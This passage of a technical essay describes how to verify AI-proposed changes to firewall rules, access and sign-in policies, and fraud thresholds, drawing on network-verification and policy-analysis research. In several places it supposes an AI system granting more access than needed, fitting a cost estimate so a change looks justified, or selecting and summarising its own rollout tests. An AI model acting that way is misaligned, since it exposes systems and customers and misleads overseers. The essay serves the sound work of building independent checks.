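| 10.1.2.0 to 10.1.2.255 | 256 | Permit | Permit | Correct |
| 10.1.3.0 to 10.1.3.255 | 256 | Deny | Permit | Unintended |
| 10.1.4.0 to 10.1.4.255 | 256 | Deny | Permit | Correct |
| 10.1.5.0 to 10.1.255.255 | 64,256 | Deny | Permit | Unintended |
| All others | About 4.3 billion | Deny | Deny | Correct |

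There are 512 + 256 + 64,256 = 65,024 unintended addresses, which is also 65,536 − 512. The new office can reach the database, so the second condition holds, but the first one fails. The validator rejects the change and can show the requester an address that should not have access, such as 10.1.7.20.

This change would have passed a check against the standing rule "the database is never reachable from the internet". Addresses that begin with 10 are reserved for private networks, so none of the 65,024 is on the public internet. But an intruder who controlled any machine in the range could now try to connect to the database.

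A stricter invariant, "only 10.1.2.0/24 may reach the database", would have blocked both the faulty change and the correct one. Somebody would have to rewrite it for every approved request, which amounts to writing a change specification each time. Invariants are still necessary because a relational check accepts any change that matches its specification. If somebody requests internet access to the database, only the invariant would block it.

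### Comparing whole networks

In a large network, a change can also affect traffic it was not meant to affect. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change at a large cloud provider that was supposed to move some traffic between two regions onto a different path. AI was not involved. The first attempt had no effect. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error also diverted other traffic. The engineers had to read 46 groups of differences, and while they dealt with the diverted traffic, they missed that the traffic they had meant to move was also taking a wrong path. They needed four attempts over three weeks.

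The engineers already had a tool that checked invariants, but it did not help with these errors because they would have had to write down the correct path for all the other traffic, in a network with about a million traffic classes. A relational specification can cover the other traffic with a single statement that it stays the same. The specification for this change, which moved more than 100,000 traffic flows, took roughly ten lines. When Xu and colleagues ran their tool, Rela, on the second attempt, it reported both errors at once.

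They also wrote specifications for every high-risk change, at least a few dozen, that the provider's technical committee had reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. Rela's language could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten terms. For half of the changes, the specification only had to state that no traffic should change. Such changes can still be dangerous, because an engineer who tidies up a configuration may alter its behaviour without noticing. An AI system asked to simplify a long firewall rule list could make the same mistake.

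### Why some checks take microseconds and others take minutes

The three tools' published speeds differ enormously:

| Tool | Input | What it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-net | One forwarding rule added or removed | Whether packets could travel in a loop | 41 microseconds on average on the largest data set |
| Vercel | One rule change, with filter rules present | Whether traffic could reach its destination | Under 91 microseconds on average |
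| Rela | A backbone of over 1,000 routers, before and after a change | Whether only the intended paths changed | Half within 93 seconds, 80% within 20 minutes |

Twenty minutes is about 30 million times as long as 41 microseconds. Part of the difference is that Delta-net keeps the current state of the network in memory and updates only the classes that one rule affects, whereas Rela goes through every class in two complete snapshots. Rela's check is also harder than a simple search for loops, because it compares the exact paths of each class with a written pattern. Describing those paths by individual router connections instead of by router made Rela about ten times slower.

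Delta-net receives forwarding rules that the network has already computed, whereas Rela needs a simulator to calculate the paths from the configuration files. The simulation took 140 minutes for both snapshots, which is not included in the 20 minutes. A typical change would therefore take about two hours and twenty minutes to check, far too slow for the earlier worked example, where a check was worth a wait of at most 6.4 minutes. An operator could shorten the wait by simulating the current network in advance.

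The validator can check a change to a single firewall's rule list without such a simulation, because it only has to compare two lists, as in the database example. It needs a simulation when a change alters the route that traffic takes, because the traffic might then bypass the firewall.

None of these studies timed a comparison of two real firewall rule lists. Delta-net's tests covered only forwarding rules. Singh and colleagues state that Delta-net cannot model filter rules at all, though the Delta-net paper describes an extension for header fields that take one exact value. For their own filtering test, Singh and colleagues made rules from the destination addresses in existing data sets, because none of those sets contained real filter rules. Real firewall rules also restrict sources and ports, and would probably take longer to check.

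In a live network, the checker also has to find out the current state of every device. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Switch as a Verifier* that a central server collecting this information becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Their design spreads the checking across the network devices. In their tests, it was up to 1,250 times faster than earlier tools when many rules changed at once.

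### What operators use

Some of the largest operators check changes this way every day. Alibaba uses a tool called Hoyan on the network that connects its sites around the world. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *New Evolution of Hoyan* that the tool handles on the order of 100 requests a week, prevents on the order of ten incidents a year, and helped cut the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. These figures come from the tool's developers, and other improvements may have contributed to the drop. They also cover network changes in general, not AI-driven ones.

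Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University presented a verifier for networks of more than 10,000 switches in *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, engineers at the cloud provider that Xu and colleagues studied still checked most changes by reading lists of differences. A list could contain more than 10,000 entries, and an experienced engineer could get through only tens a day. The provider had begun to add Rela to its process for approving changes.

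Most networks have no such tool. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a recent survey in which the most common reason network operators gave was that existing tools did not support the protocols and features their networks used. For a company with an ordinary office network, a tool may therefore be able to check the firewall's rule list but not the routes that lead traffic to the firewall.

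### Firewall rules written by language models

The published tests of language models on firewall rules are few and small. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) describes a prototype in which an administrator types a request in plain English. A language model turns the request into a structured record, with fields such as source, destination and protocol, and an ordinary program converts the record into commands for a Palo Alto firewall. The output exactly matched the expected answer in about 85% of the hand-written test cases. Some of the failures may have been harmless variations. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli attribute most of the failures to ambiguous requests and unusual command syntax.

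Their prototype has a safety gate that blocks any rule allowing traffic from anywhere to anywhere, and any rule that lacks a source, destination or protocol. It then passes the commands to Batfish, a widely used program that reads network devices' configuration files and models how the network would behave. The prototype uses Batfish only to confirm that the commands are valid and that every object they name exists, and Batfish's warnings don't stop the process. The faulty change in the database example would pass all these checks, because 10.1.0.0/16 is a specific source and the command is valid.

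Batfish also has a function called *searchFilters*, used by Mondal and colleagues, which looks for packets that a rule list would treat in a specified way. A validator could use it to search for a packet that the new rules would let through to the database from outside the two approved blocks. If it found none, the new rules would admit no unintended sources. In this case it would find one immediately. Batfish can compare two versions of a network as well, but according to Xu and colleagues, a person must still judge whether the differences are correct.

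Mondal and colleagues focused mainly on where a new rule belongs in the list, which a language model cannot infer if the request leaves it open. In their design, GPT-4 writes the rule without seeing the rest of the list, and Batfish checks it against a specification. A separate program then finds an example whose treatment depends on the rule's position, and the user chooses the right result. Each choice eliminates half of the remaining positions, so a list with 100 overlapping rules would need about seven choices. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, but the test covered only routing policies on three routers, and the prototype could not yet insert rules into access lists.

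Soares, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, asked four AI tools to write the control program for a simulated network, including a firewall. Given a one-sentence request, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek produced firewalls that worked after corrections, but BlackBox.ai's never worked. Given a detailed request that included some existing code, all four produced firewalls that worked without corrections. Each firewall ran on four small network layouts, so the tests could show that it handled those cases correctly but could not rule out unwanted openings elsewhere.

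Two related studies measured how often models produced valid output. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), only a third of the network configurations had valid syntax before an automatic checker sent errors back to the model. This process fixed 87.5% of the faulty ones within five rounds. The remaining errors included missing deny rules, which can let through traffic that somebody meant to block. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested rules for intrusion detection systems, which raise alarms about suspicious traffic instead of blocking it. In one scenario, about 55% of the valid rules had needed at least one correction.

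These studies used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are old by late 2026, and current models probably make fewer syntax errors. But *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure networks, points out that a device may accept a command that doesn't produce the intended behaviour. The 10.1.0.0/16 rule is an example.

### When the model differs from the device

A checker works with a model of the firewall, and the real device may behave differently. Manufacturers depart from published standards, their documentation has gaps, and software updates change how devices behave. One alternative is emulation, which runs the manufacturer's actual software on an ordinary computer. According to *Aether* (2026), emulation catches peculiarities that models miss, but needs much more computing power and time. It also covers only one situation per run, whereas a model can cover every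 packet and every possible link failure at once.

Protogeros and colleagues combined the two approaches by having AI coding agents correct a checker's model. For each test network, they obtained the routes from a trusted reference, either emulated routers or Batfish. The checker's model had to accept those routes and no others, and whenever it failed, an agent revised it. The agents added three routing features this way, at a cost of $19 to $42 per run.

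For one feature, the agents first followed the published standard, which applies two tie-breaking rules in a particular order. The reference applied them in the opposite order, and the agents corrected the model only after a test exposed the difference. By the end, each model agreed with its reference on all of its 544 to 648 tests. But in several runs, a model that had passed every existing test then failed a new one, so a perfect score did not show that the model was correct. Another limitation is that the work concerned routing, not firewall rules.

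An AI system that maintains the checker in this way should not also make the changes that the checker evaluates. After a change goes live, the operator can also test the real firewall. In the database example, a connection from 10.1.4.20 should succeed and one from 10.1.7.20 should fail. Two connections cannot prove that the whole rule set is right, but they would reveal a firewall that had not applied the new rule. If the operator first applies the change to a single firewall, as in a staged release, the test can catch this fault before the change reaches the others.

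### Firewalls that remember connections

Most modern firewalls are stateful, which means they track open connections. When an employee opens a website, the firewall lets the reply in because it has recorded the request, but it would block the same packet without a prior request. Its decision depends on earlier traffic as well as the packet's header, so a function of the header alone can't fully describe the firewall. A firewall that can track *n* connections, each either open or closed, has up to 2ⁿ possible states. Rela handles only stateless forwarding.

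*Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (2014) expressed the hope that operators would demand simplified models of middleboxes from their vendors. It gave two uses for these models: checking that the whole network meets its invariants, and detecting a middlebox that departs from its prescribed behaviour.

Without such a model, a validator can still check who is allowed to start a connection, which covers the database example. It should check each direction separately. If a change lets the database server open connections to the internet, the firewall will also let the replies in, even though no rule permits incoming traffic. Some firewalls also let existing connections continue after a rule changes, so restoring the old rules may not disconnect an intruder who got in while the faulty rule was live. The operator should therefore also close any connections that the old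 rules would have refused.

### When the specification is wrong

A relational check is only as good as the description of the intended change. If the specification for the database request had listed 10.1.0.0/16, the set of unintended addresses would have been empty and the validator would have approved the change. This could easily happen if the AI system wrote both the rule and the specification, because one misunderstanding would appear in both. In the design by Mondal and colleagues, GPT-4 writes both, and the user has to check the specification by hand. That is manageable for a single rule, but it relies entirely on a person who may be tired or in a hurry.

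People can also introduce the error when they word a request. Soares and colleagues meant to ask for a program that blocked test messages between even-numbered and odd-numbered computers, but a small slip made the request ambiguous, and three of the four AI tools misinterpreted it. Names can be ambiguous too. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli note that "Payroll" might refer to an outside service, an internal group of addresses or a type of application. If the company's list of names is out of date, a valid rule can still open the wrong system.

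A specification can also be too strict. When Xu and colleagues checked the first attempt at the backbone change, Rela reported 17 differences that turned out to be harmless side effects or faults in the simulator. They added these to the specification as permitted changes so that the engineers did not have to review them again. The AI system should not be able to edit these exceptions or the gate's other rules.

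The person who asked for the access should therefore supply the addresses, or confirm them from a source that the AI system cannot edit. The validator can make mistakes easier to notice by reporting how many new addresses the change would admit. Someone who wanted to admit one office of 256 addresses is likely to question a report of 65,280 new ones, even if the specification and the rule agree. An organisation could also require a second person to confirm any change that admits more than a set number of new addresses, such as 1,024.

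## Checking an authentication or access change

A firewall handles a packet according to a few header fields. Rules for people's access depend on more information, such as group membership and how risky a sign-in looks. A program can still compare two versions of these rules exactly, but only to the extent that it has that information.

### Sign-in rules and permission rules

A sign-in rule may require different proof of identity depending on the application, device, location and estimated risk. A permission rule determines what the account can do after sign-in. If a thief signs in with a stolen password, the permission rules determine whether they can read one folder or delete the whole customer database.

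AI systems tend to change sign-in rules and permissions in different ways. Sign-in rules usually sit in one central system and cover thousands of people, so an agent working on them proposes a few changes that each affect many people. Permissions are spread over many small policies, which developers often write along with each application. A coding agent can write such a policy in the same batch of files as the application, and its quickest way to fix an access error is to grant more access than the application needs.

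### Searching for newly allowed requests

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, a permission policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each statement specifies an account, an action and a resource, sometimes with conditions such as a network address. A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The order of the statements makes no difference, unlike in a firewall's rule list.

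Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, translate such a policy into a formula. For a request *x*,

allowed(*x*) = (*A*₁(*x*) ∨ *A*₂(*x*) ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁(*x*) ∨ *D*₂(*x*) ∨ …).

Each *A* is an allow statement and each *D* a deny statement, and the symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". To compare two policies, the validator looks for a request that satisfies

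new(*x*) ∧ ¬old(*x*).

It gives this formula to an SMT solver, a program that can analyze text patterns, numbers and network addresses without trying every request. If the solver proves that the new policy allows no request that the old one denied, the change added no access. Repeating the check with the policies swapped shows whether anyone lost access.

Backes and colleagues illustrate the method with a folder of course materials. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students may not read the answers. If an AI system replaced the first policy with the second, nobody would lose access, so nobody would complain. But the exception covers only students, so anyone outside the university could now read the answers.

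In another example from the same paper, two policies that differ by a single term are both meant to accept messages from one named source. The first requires the source to be present and correct, but the second checks it only if it is present, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. A person comparing the two texts could easily overlook the difference.

### CheckNoNewAccess

AWS offers this comparison as CheckNoNewAccess. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets users start and stop only the servers that list them as the owner. The new policy allows the same actions without the ownership condition, so the check fails. The check needs only the text of the policies, so it can run before anything goes live. AWS's sample release pipeline deploys a change only if the checks succeed.

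The same function can test an invariant if the validator compares the new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the old version. AWS's sample reference policy allows everything except passing certain sensitive roles to another service, because a developer could gain extra privileges by doing so. A companion check, CheckAccessNotGranted, rejects any policy that permits one of a specified list of actions, such as switching off the audit log.

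Deliberate grants also fail CheckNoNewAccess because they add access too. To allow intended grants, the validator can add the requested permission to the old policy and use the result as the reference policy. The check then fails only if the AI system has granted more access than someone requested.

The main limit of the analysis is that it considers only the supplied policies. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* calls this "environment-agnostic". The analysis can't establish, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. It would also miss an AI system adding a developer to a group that already controls the payroll database, because no policy text changes. The gate therefore has to check changes to group membership as well as changes to policies.

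A later comparison can catch some of what the gate misses. According to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, Microsoft has added a "Drift Detection" function to Entra, its identity service. It produces daily reports on accounts with more or fewer permissions than intended. A wrong permission could still be live for up to a day before it appears in a report.

In rare cases the solver can't determine whether a policy grants new access, so the check fails. This adds a few false blocks but keeps the miss rate low. After a failure, AWS identifies one faulty statement at a time, so a policy with several faults needs several rounds of correction.

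Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova, the engine behind the check, on a million randomly selected policy questions, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. The problem it solves is very hard in the worst case, so Zelkova runs several solvers at once, uses the first answer and returns "unknown" if they run out of time. A later Amazon paper, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, reports that checking whether a policy is open to the public takes under three seconds for 99.999% of policies. One of the solvers, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

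None of these figures measures how long CheckNoNewAccess takes, since it calls Zelkova repeatedly for each policy. But even 50 calls of 160 milliseconds each would take only eight seconds, so there is little reason to skip the check.

### Finding sign-ins that need weaker proof

CheckNoNewAccess works only on AWS permission policies, so a validator needs a separate model for sign-in rules. The same search works if each request has two parts: the circumstances *c* (account, application, device, location and risk) and the evidence *e* that the person presents. The validator looks for a case in which

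new(*c*, *e*) ∧ ¬old(*c*, *e*).

In such a case, evidence that was previously insufficient is now enough.

Some proofs have no clear order from weakest to strongest, so the check doesn't rank them, although ranking would be simpler. Suppose the old rule requires a code from a phone and the new one requires a company laptop. The search finds that somebody with the laptop but no phone can now get in. Running it again with the two rules swapped shows that somebody with a phone and a private laptop is now locked out. A reviewer can then judge both effects, one of which a ranking would have hidden.

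The model must include the current members of every group, because the effect of a rule that exempts a group depends on who is in it. It must also match the platform's real behaviour, which can change even when the customer's rules do not. Microsoft began such a change on 27 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Conditional Access enforcement change coming to Microsoft Entra* (2026). Policies that cover all resources with some exceptions had not applied to applications that requested only basic information, such as a user's profile. Under the change, users of those applications could be asked for a second proof of identity. A model built in February would have become wrong without anyone editing a policy. The validator should therefore keep comparing its predictions with real sign-ins, and stop approving changes if they differ.

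### An exemption for 1,900 accounts instead of 40

Suppose a company requires a password and a phone code to sign in, and 40 contractors can't get the code because they have no company phone. A manager asks an AI system to let them in. All 40 belong to a group called External, so the system exempts that group from the phone code. The group has 1,900 members, including two administrators added years ago to test the contractors' portal.

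The logical check compares the two rules using the group's membership list. It finds 1,900 accounts that can now sign in with only a password. The manager asked for 40, so 1,860 are unintended. The validator can also give a specific example, such as one of the administrators signing in from an unknown laptop abroad, even if no such sign-in has ever happened.

Suppose the validator also replays the last 30 days of sign-in attempts, which involve 1,310 of the 1,900 accounts. The replay confirms that the 40 contractors would get in. It also shows that the new rule would have allowed nine attempts from a country where the company has no staff, in which somebody entered the correct password but failed the phone step. This suggests that attackers may already hold some of the passwords, which the logical check can't show. But the replay doesn't test the 590 accounts with no sign-in attempts in that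 period, including one that an administrator uses only for a yearly recovery exercise.

The invariant "every administrator must give two proofs of identity" fails for both administrators. It would also have blocked a mistaken request for the whole group, which the logical check would have accepted. But the invariant is not enough on its own. If the AI system removed the two administrators from the group and tried again, the invariant would hold even though 1,858 other accounts were still exempt by mistake.

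A better solution is to list the 40 accounts individually and give each contractor a hardware security key to use instead of the phone. The search would then find that a password and a security key have become enough to log in to exactly 40 accounts, as intended. If the keys take a week to arrive, a temporary exemption for those 40 accounts should expire automatically.

Exempting a group also causes problems later, because anyone who joins it gets the exemption without any change to the rule. Microsoft says that in its system, an administrator who approves a suggestion to add users to a policy becomes the owner of a new group that holds them. Changes to the membership of such groups should also go through the gate.

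### Sign-ins too rare for a replay

If a sign-in happens at regular intervals, the chance that a replay includes it is the length of the replay divided by the interval, up to 100%:

| How often the sign-in happens | Chance of appearing in 30 days of logs | Chance of appearing in 90 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| Every 91 days | 33% | 99% |
| Once a year | 8% | 25% |
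| Every two years | 4% | 12% |

A longer replay helps with quarterly sign-ins but still misses most yearly ones. The attacks that matter may not be in the logs, because an attacker may not try an account until a loosened rule makes it worthwhile. A replay that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that loosening a rule is safe.

Replay works better for changes that tighten access, because it can show which real users the new rule would stop. But the logs are still incomplete. For example, when a company introduces passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords), the logs don't show whether an employee has one if the system never asked for it.

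The validator can fill some of the gaps with invented sign-ins. It needs one for each combination of role, device and location that the rules treat differently, much as a firewall checker needs only one packet from each header class. Service owners can add rare but important cases, such as the accountant who closes the books once a year or an employee returning from long leave.

### Microsoft's agent and its phased rollout

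Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent suggests sign-in policies, such as requiring a second proof of identity or blocking outdated sign-in methods. According to Microsoft, the agent runs every 24 hours and looks for new users, applications and AI agents that no suitable policy covers. It reviews up to 300 users and 150 applications in one run.

By default, the agent can create new policies in report-only mode, which logs what a policy would have done without enforcing it. Changing an existing policy requires an administrator's approval. A preview feature connects the agent to ServiceNow, a system for managing change requests. The agent files a request with its reasons and can apply the change automatically once someone approves it. Approvers therefore have power over sign-in rules, and the company should choose them accordingly.

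The agent can plan a gradual release to enforce a policy that covers all users. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, as it stood in June 2026, describes five phases that start with small, low-risk groups. The agent selects the groups based on their size and how earlier policies affected them, and an administrator reviews and starts the plan. The system then enforces a copy of the policy on the first group, while the original stays in report-only mode for everyone and keeps collecting data.

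The administrator has to start each later phase by hand. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, the rollout pauses. The same page says the policy returns to report-only mode if the success rate drops below 90%.

In the December 2025 version, Microsoft offered an automatic mode in which the agent advanced through the phases on a schedule, but the June 2026 version no longer lists it. Microsoft may have removed it in March, when a third-party change log recorded new guidance about the agent's suggestions during a rollout (*Global Secure Access source-IP behavior and Conditional Access rollout guidance clarified*, 2026). By late June, Microsoft also had instructions for using the agent to introduce passkeys, according to the same log's entry *Deploy passkeys with the Microsoft Entra Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026).

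An administrator now controls each step, but the same agent proposes the policy, selects the test groups, monitors them and recommends whether to continue. If it overlooks some accounts that the policy will affect, it may leave them out of the early phases and then find no problem. An independent validator should read the sign-in logs directly instead of relying on the agent's summary.

The 10% limit can detect lockouts but not excessive access. The exemption in the contractor example would reduce blocked sign-ins, so it would look like an improvement by this measure. The agent mostly suggests changes that tighten security, but it also proposes merging policies that differ by up to two conditions or controls. A merged policy could be weaker than one of the originals, and the search for weaker proof would reveal this before release.

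Some lockouts also stay below the limit. Suppose a phase produces 2,000 sign-ins a day, 60 of them from a payroll team. A new policy that locks out the whole team blocks only 3% of sign-ins, so the rollout continues. An organisation could add a rule that pauses the rollout when any team or named critical account can no longer sign in.

It is unclear how much protection the administrator's approval adds. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), who all work for Microsoft, tested the agent with 162 freelance identity administrators in a simulated small organisation. Administrators who could see the agent's suggestions scored 48% higher overall than those who could not, and were 43% faster at the same level of accuracy.

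In one task, administrators had to identify which standard protections the organisation lacked. The F1 score for this task combines the share of real gaps a person found with the share of reported gaps that were real, and a perfect score is 1. The agent raised the average from 0.15 to 0.46, so even the assisted administrators made many mistakes. The trial did not measure whether they relied on the agent too much, which is what an organisation most needs to know if it expects them to catch the agent's errors. Microsoft also reports that the agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month, but that figure does not measure how many of its suggestions were wrong.

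### Emergency accounts

An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, is an administrator account for use when nobody can sign in normally. Microsoft advises organisations to exclude these accounts from new policies, so that a mistake can't lock everyone out. Microsoft's agent flags policies with no exceptions, which could cause a lockout, and policies with too many. Customers can also give the agent written instructions, for example to exclude the "Break Glass" group from any policy that requires a second proof of identity.

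A language model may fail to follow an instruction, so after every change the validator should check that each emergency account can still sign in with its stored credentials. The check should cover the devices and locations people would use in a crisis, and assume that the phone and office networks might be down.

Excluding break-glass accounts from the ordinary rules creates a risk, because an attacker who joins the break-glass group is also exempt. The gate should reject any AI-driven change to the group's membership. The invariant on administrators needs a separate condition for these emergency accounts, such as requiring a hardware security key kept in a safe.

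Emergency sign-ins rarely appear in a replay, so someone should test the emergency accounts regularly and after any change that broadly tightens access. The administrator who applied the change should stay signed in until the test succeeds, in case they need to restore the old rule.

### Cut-offs that adapt to risk

Many identity systems give each sign-in a risk score, based on signals such as an unfamiliar device, and require stronger proof of identity when the score is above a cut-off. If an AI system keeps adjusting the cut-off, the validator can approve a range of values in advance instead of checking each adjustment.

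Suppose sign-in scores run from 0 to 100, and the system requires a second proof whenever the score is at or above a cut-off *k*, which the AI system may set anywhere from 40 to 60. Any sign-in that avoids the second proof at a lower cut-off also avoids it at 60. Checking the rules at *k* = 60 therefore covers the worst case for excessive access, and checking them at *k* = 40 covers the worst case for lockouts. Some requirements, such as two proofs for every administrator, should not depend on the score.

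This method assumes that a given score keeps the same meaning. If a new version of the scoring model gives lower scores, fewer sign-ins will reach the cut-off even though nobody has moved it. Suppose the old model would have required a second proof for 4,000 of last month's 100,000 sign-ins, and the new model for 2,500. A replay might show that 2,100 sign-ins lost the requirement and 600 gained it, for a net drop of 1,500. The reviewer should look at the 2,100, starting with any that turned out to be attacks.

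In October 2026, Microsoft announced Adaptive Conditional Access and Dynamic Permissions for AI agents' own accounts. These controls limit what an agent can reach and do based on its task, its current risk and company policy (The Indian Express, *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*). An agent's permissions can shrink or expire as its task changes, and higher-impact actions can require human approval (Help Net Security, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*, 2026). Company-wide policies also prevent an agent from gaining authority its user lacks.

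That last restriction puts an upper limit on permissions that otherwise keep changing. A validator can test it with the same search as before, looking for a request that the agent's permissions allow but the user's do not. It has to repeat the search when the user's permissions shrink, because an agent that was within the limit may then exceed it.

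## Checking a change to a fraud threshold

A new fraud threshold affects only payments that score between the old value and the new one. A validator can easily identify these payments, but it has to estimate how many are fraudulent, because no program can deduce that from the rule.

### The threshold with the lowest cost

Here the fraud model estimates the probability, *p*, that each payment is fraudulent, instead of scoring it from 0 to 100 as in the earlier examples. The bank blocks the payment if *p* is above the threshold.

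Let *L* be the average loss when a fraud goes through. Let *c* be the average cost of stopping a good payment, which includes staff time and the business lost when the customer switches to another card. Accepting a payment costs *p* × *L* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Rearranging gives *p* × (*c* + *L*) > *c*, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

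*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If *L* is £120 and *c* is £5, *p*\* is 5/125 = 0.04. The bank should start blocking when the chance of fraud reaches 4%, even though 96% of the payments at that level are honest.

Suppose an AI system raises the threshold from 0.04 to 0.08 at a bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day. On a typical day, 3,000 payments fall between the two values, with an average *p* of 0.06. The change lets through 3,000 × 0.06 = 180 frauds, which cost £21,600. It also spares 2,820 good payments, which saves £14,100. The net loss is £7,500 a day.

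The AI system could make 0.08 look correct by using an estimate of £10.43 for *c* in the formula instead of £5. This cost is hard to estimate, partly because some customers leave without complaining. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, and states that this is an experimental assumption. Somebody outside the AI system, such as the bank's finance staff, should therefore set *c* and *L*.

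A single threshold is a simplification, because the loss depends on the payment amount. With *c* at £5, the best threshold is 0.2 for a payment that would lose £20 and 0.0025 for one that would lose £1,995. *FraudFox* (2026) shows that the best boundary is a curve defined by both the amount and the probability of fraud. If an AI system adjusts such a curve, the validator can repeat the calculation for several ranges of amounts.

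Many banks also send doubtful payments to an analyst. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives the best cut-offs for this arrangement, using a medical example and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. If a review costs £3, the bank should accept payments with a fraud probability below 3/120 = 0.025, block those above 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and review the rest. Reviews are never worthwhile if they cost £4.80 or more.

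### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the model is calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match the observed rates. About 6% of the payments with a *p* of 0.06 should turn out to be fraudulent. In the example, the actual fraud rate among the 3,000 payments determines whether the change helps or harms the bank:

| Actual fraud rate | Frauds let through | Cost of fraud | Saving on good payments | Net result per day |
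|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | £10,800 | £14,550 | £3,750 gain |
| 4% | 120 | £14,400 | £14,400 | No difference |
| 6% | 180 | £21,600 | £14,100 | £7,500 loss |
| 9% | 270 | £32,400 | £13,650 | £18,750 loss |

If the model overstates the risk of these payments by a factor of two, the AI system was right to raise the threshold.

To check calibration, the validator groups past payments by their stated probability of fraud and compares each group's average probability with its observed fraud rate. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise). Most payments carry almost no risk and dominate this average, so the overall score can be good even when the probabilities near the threshold are wrong. If the bank knew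 the outcomes of 3,000 payments in the affected range, it could measure a 6% fraud rate to within about 0.9 percentage points (at 95% confidence), which is enough to distinguish it from the break-even rate of 4%.

A confidence correction fitted to all cases can lead to worse decisions in the important ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which did not use payment data, tested decisions in which a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review. For one model, such a correction raised the average cost per item from 0.83 to 1.01. For another, a threshold chosen to minimise the cost of only a handful of past errors resulted in a cost of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the cost formula. A validator should be wary of a fraud threshold that an AI system has fitted to a few dozen frauds.

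Retraining can disturb calibration as well. Developers often give frauds extra weight in training because frauds are rare and expensive, but *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) found that, for card payments, this weighting damages the calibration the cost formula depends on. In the same tests, though, calibration mattered less than how well the model ranked payments by risk. The validator should therefore also compare how much fraud the old and new models catch when each blocks the same number of payments.

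Some systems use only the ranking of the scores. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payment company Ant International that intervenes on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. Its training gives fraudulent and honest payments equal total weight, so its scores would overstate the risk if used in the formula uncorrected. Using a fixed share also has a weakness, because the system still intervenes on only 0.5% of payments on a day when fraud doubles.

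### Why recent data mislead

Customers often notice a fraud only when they read their statement, and some wait before reporting it. Han and colleagues measured these delays for payments made in April and May 2026:

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud reports received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

It took 135 days for 99% of the reports to arrive. The percentages leave out any fraud that was still unreported in late October.

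With these delays, a bank that raised its threshold to 0.08 would know about only 118 of each day's 180 additional frauds after 30 days. If it assumed that the other 2,882 payments were good, it would calculate a fraud cost of £14,160 and a saving of £14,410, so the change would seem to gain £250 a day when it actually loses £7,500. The bank can correct for the delay by dividing the 118 reports by 0.655, which gives 180, but only if customers are reporting at their usual speed. If a new kind of fraud took victims longer to notice, the correction would be too small.

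Victims' fraud reports come too late to stop an instant payment. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, an accepted payment settles immediately and irreversibly, and attempts to recover the money start only after the victim notices and complains. Restoring the old threshold stops further losses but does not recover the money already sent.

Blocked payments are a more serious problem, because the bank never learns whether they were fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) explains that a test using only the outcomes of accepted cases is systematically biased. In the example, the bank has been blocking all 3,000 daily payments that the new threshold would accept, so it has no outcomes for them. A change that tightens the threshold is easier to check. If the AI system lowered the threshold from 0.08 to 0.04,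 the bank would already have accepted payments like those it would now block, and could look up how they turned out.

Criminals also react to the threshold. Han and colleagues traced one payer who tried a new card on the same device after a refusal, then changed both the card and the device after a second refusal. The third attempt, 120 seconds after the first, succeeded. In a group of histories dominated by such behaviour, the median gap between a refusal and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. People who probe this way would soon discover a looser threshold. If they got another 100 frauds a day past it, the bank's net loss would rise from £7,500 to £19,500 a day, an increase the bank could not have predicted from past data.

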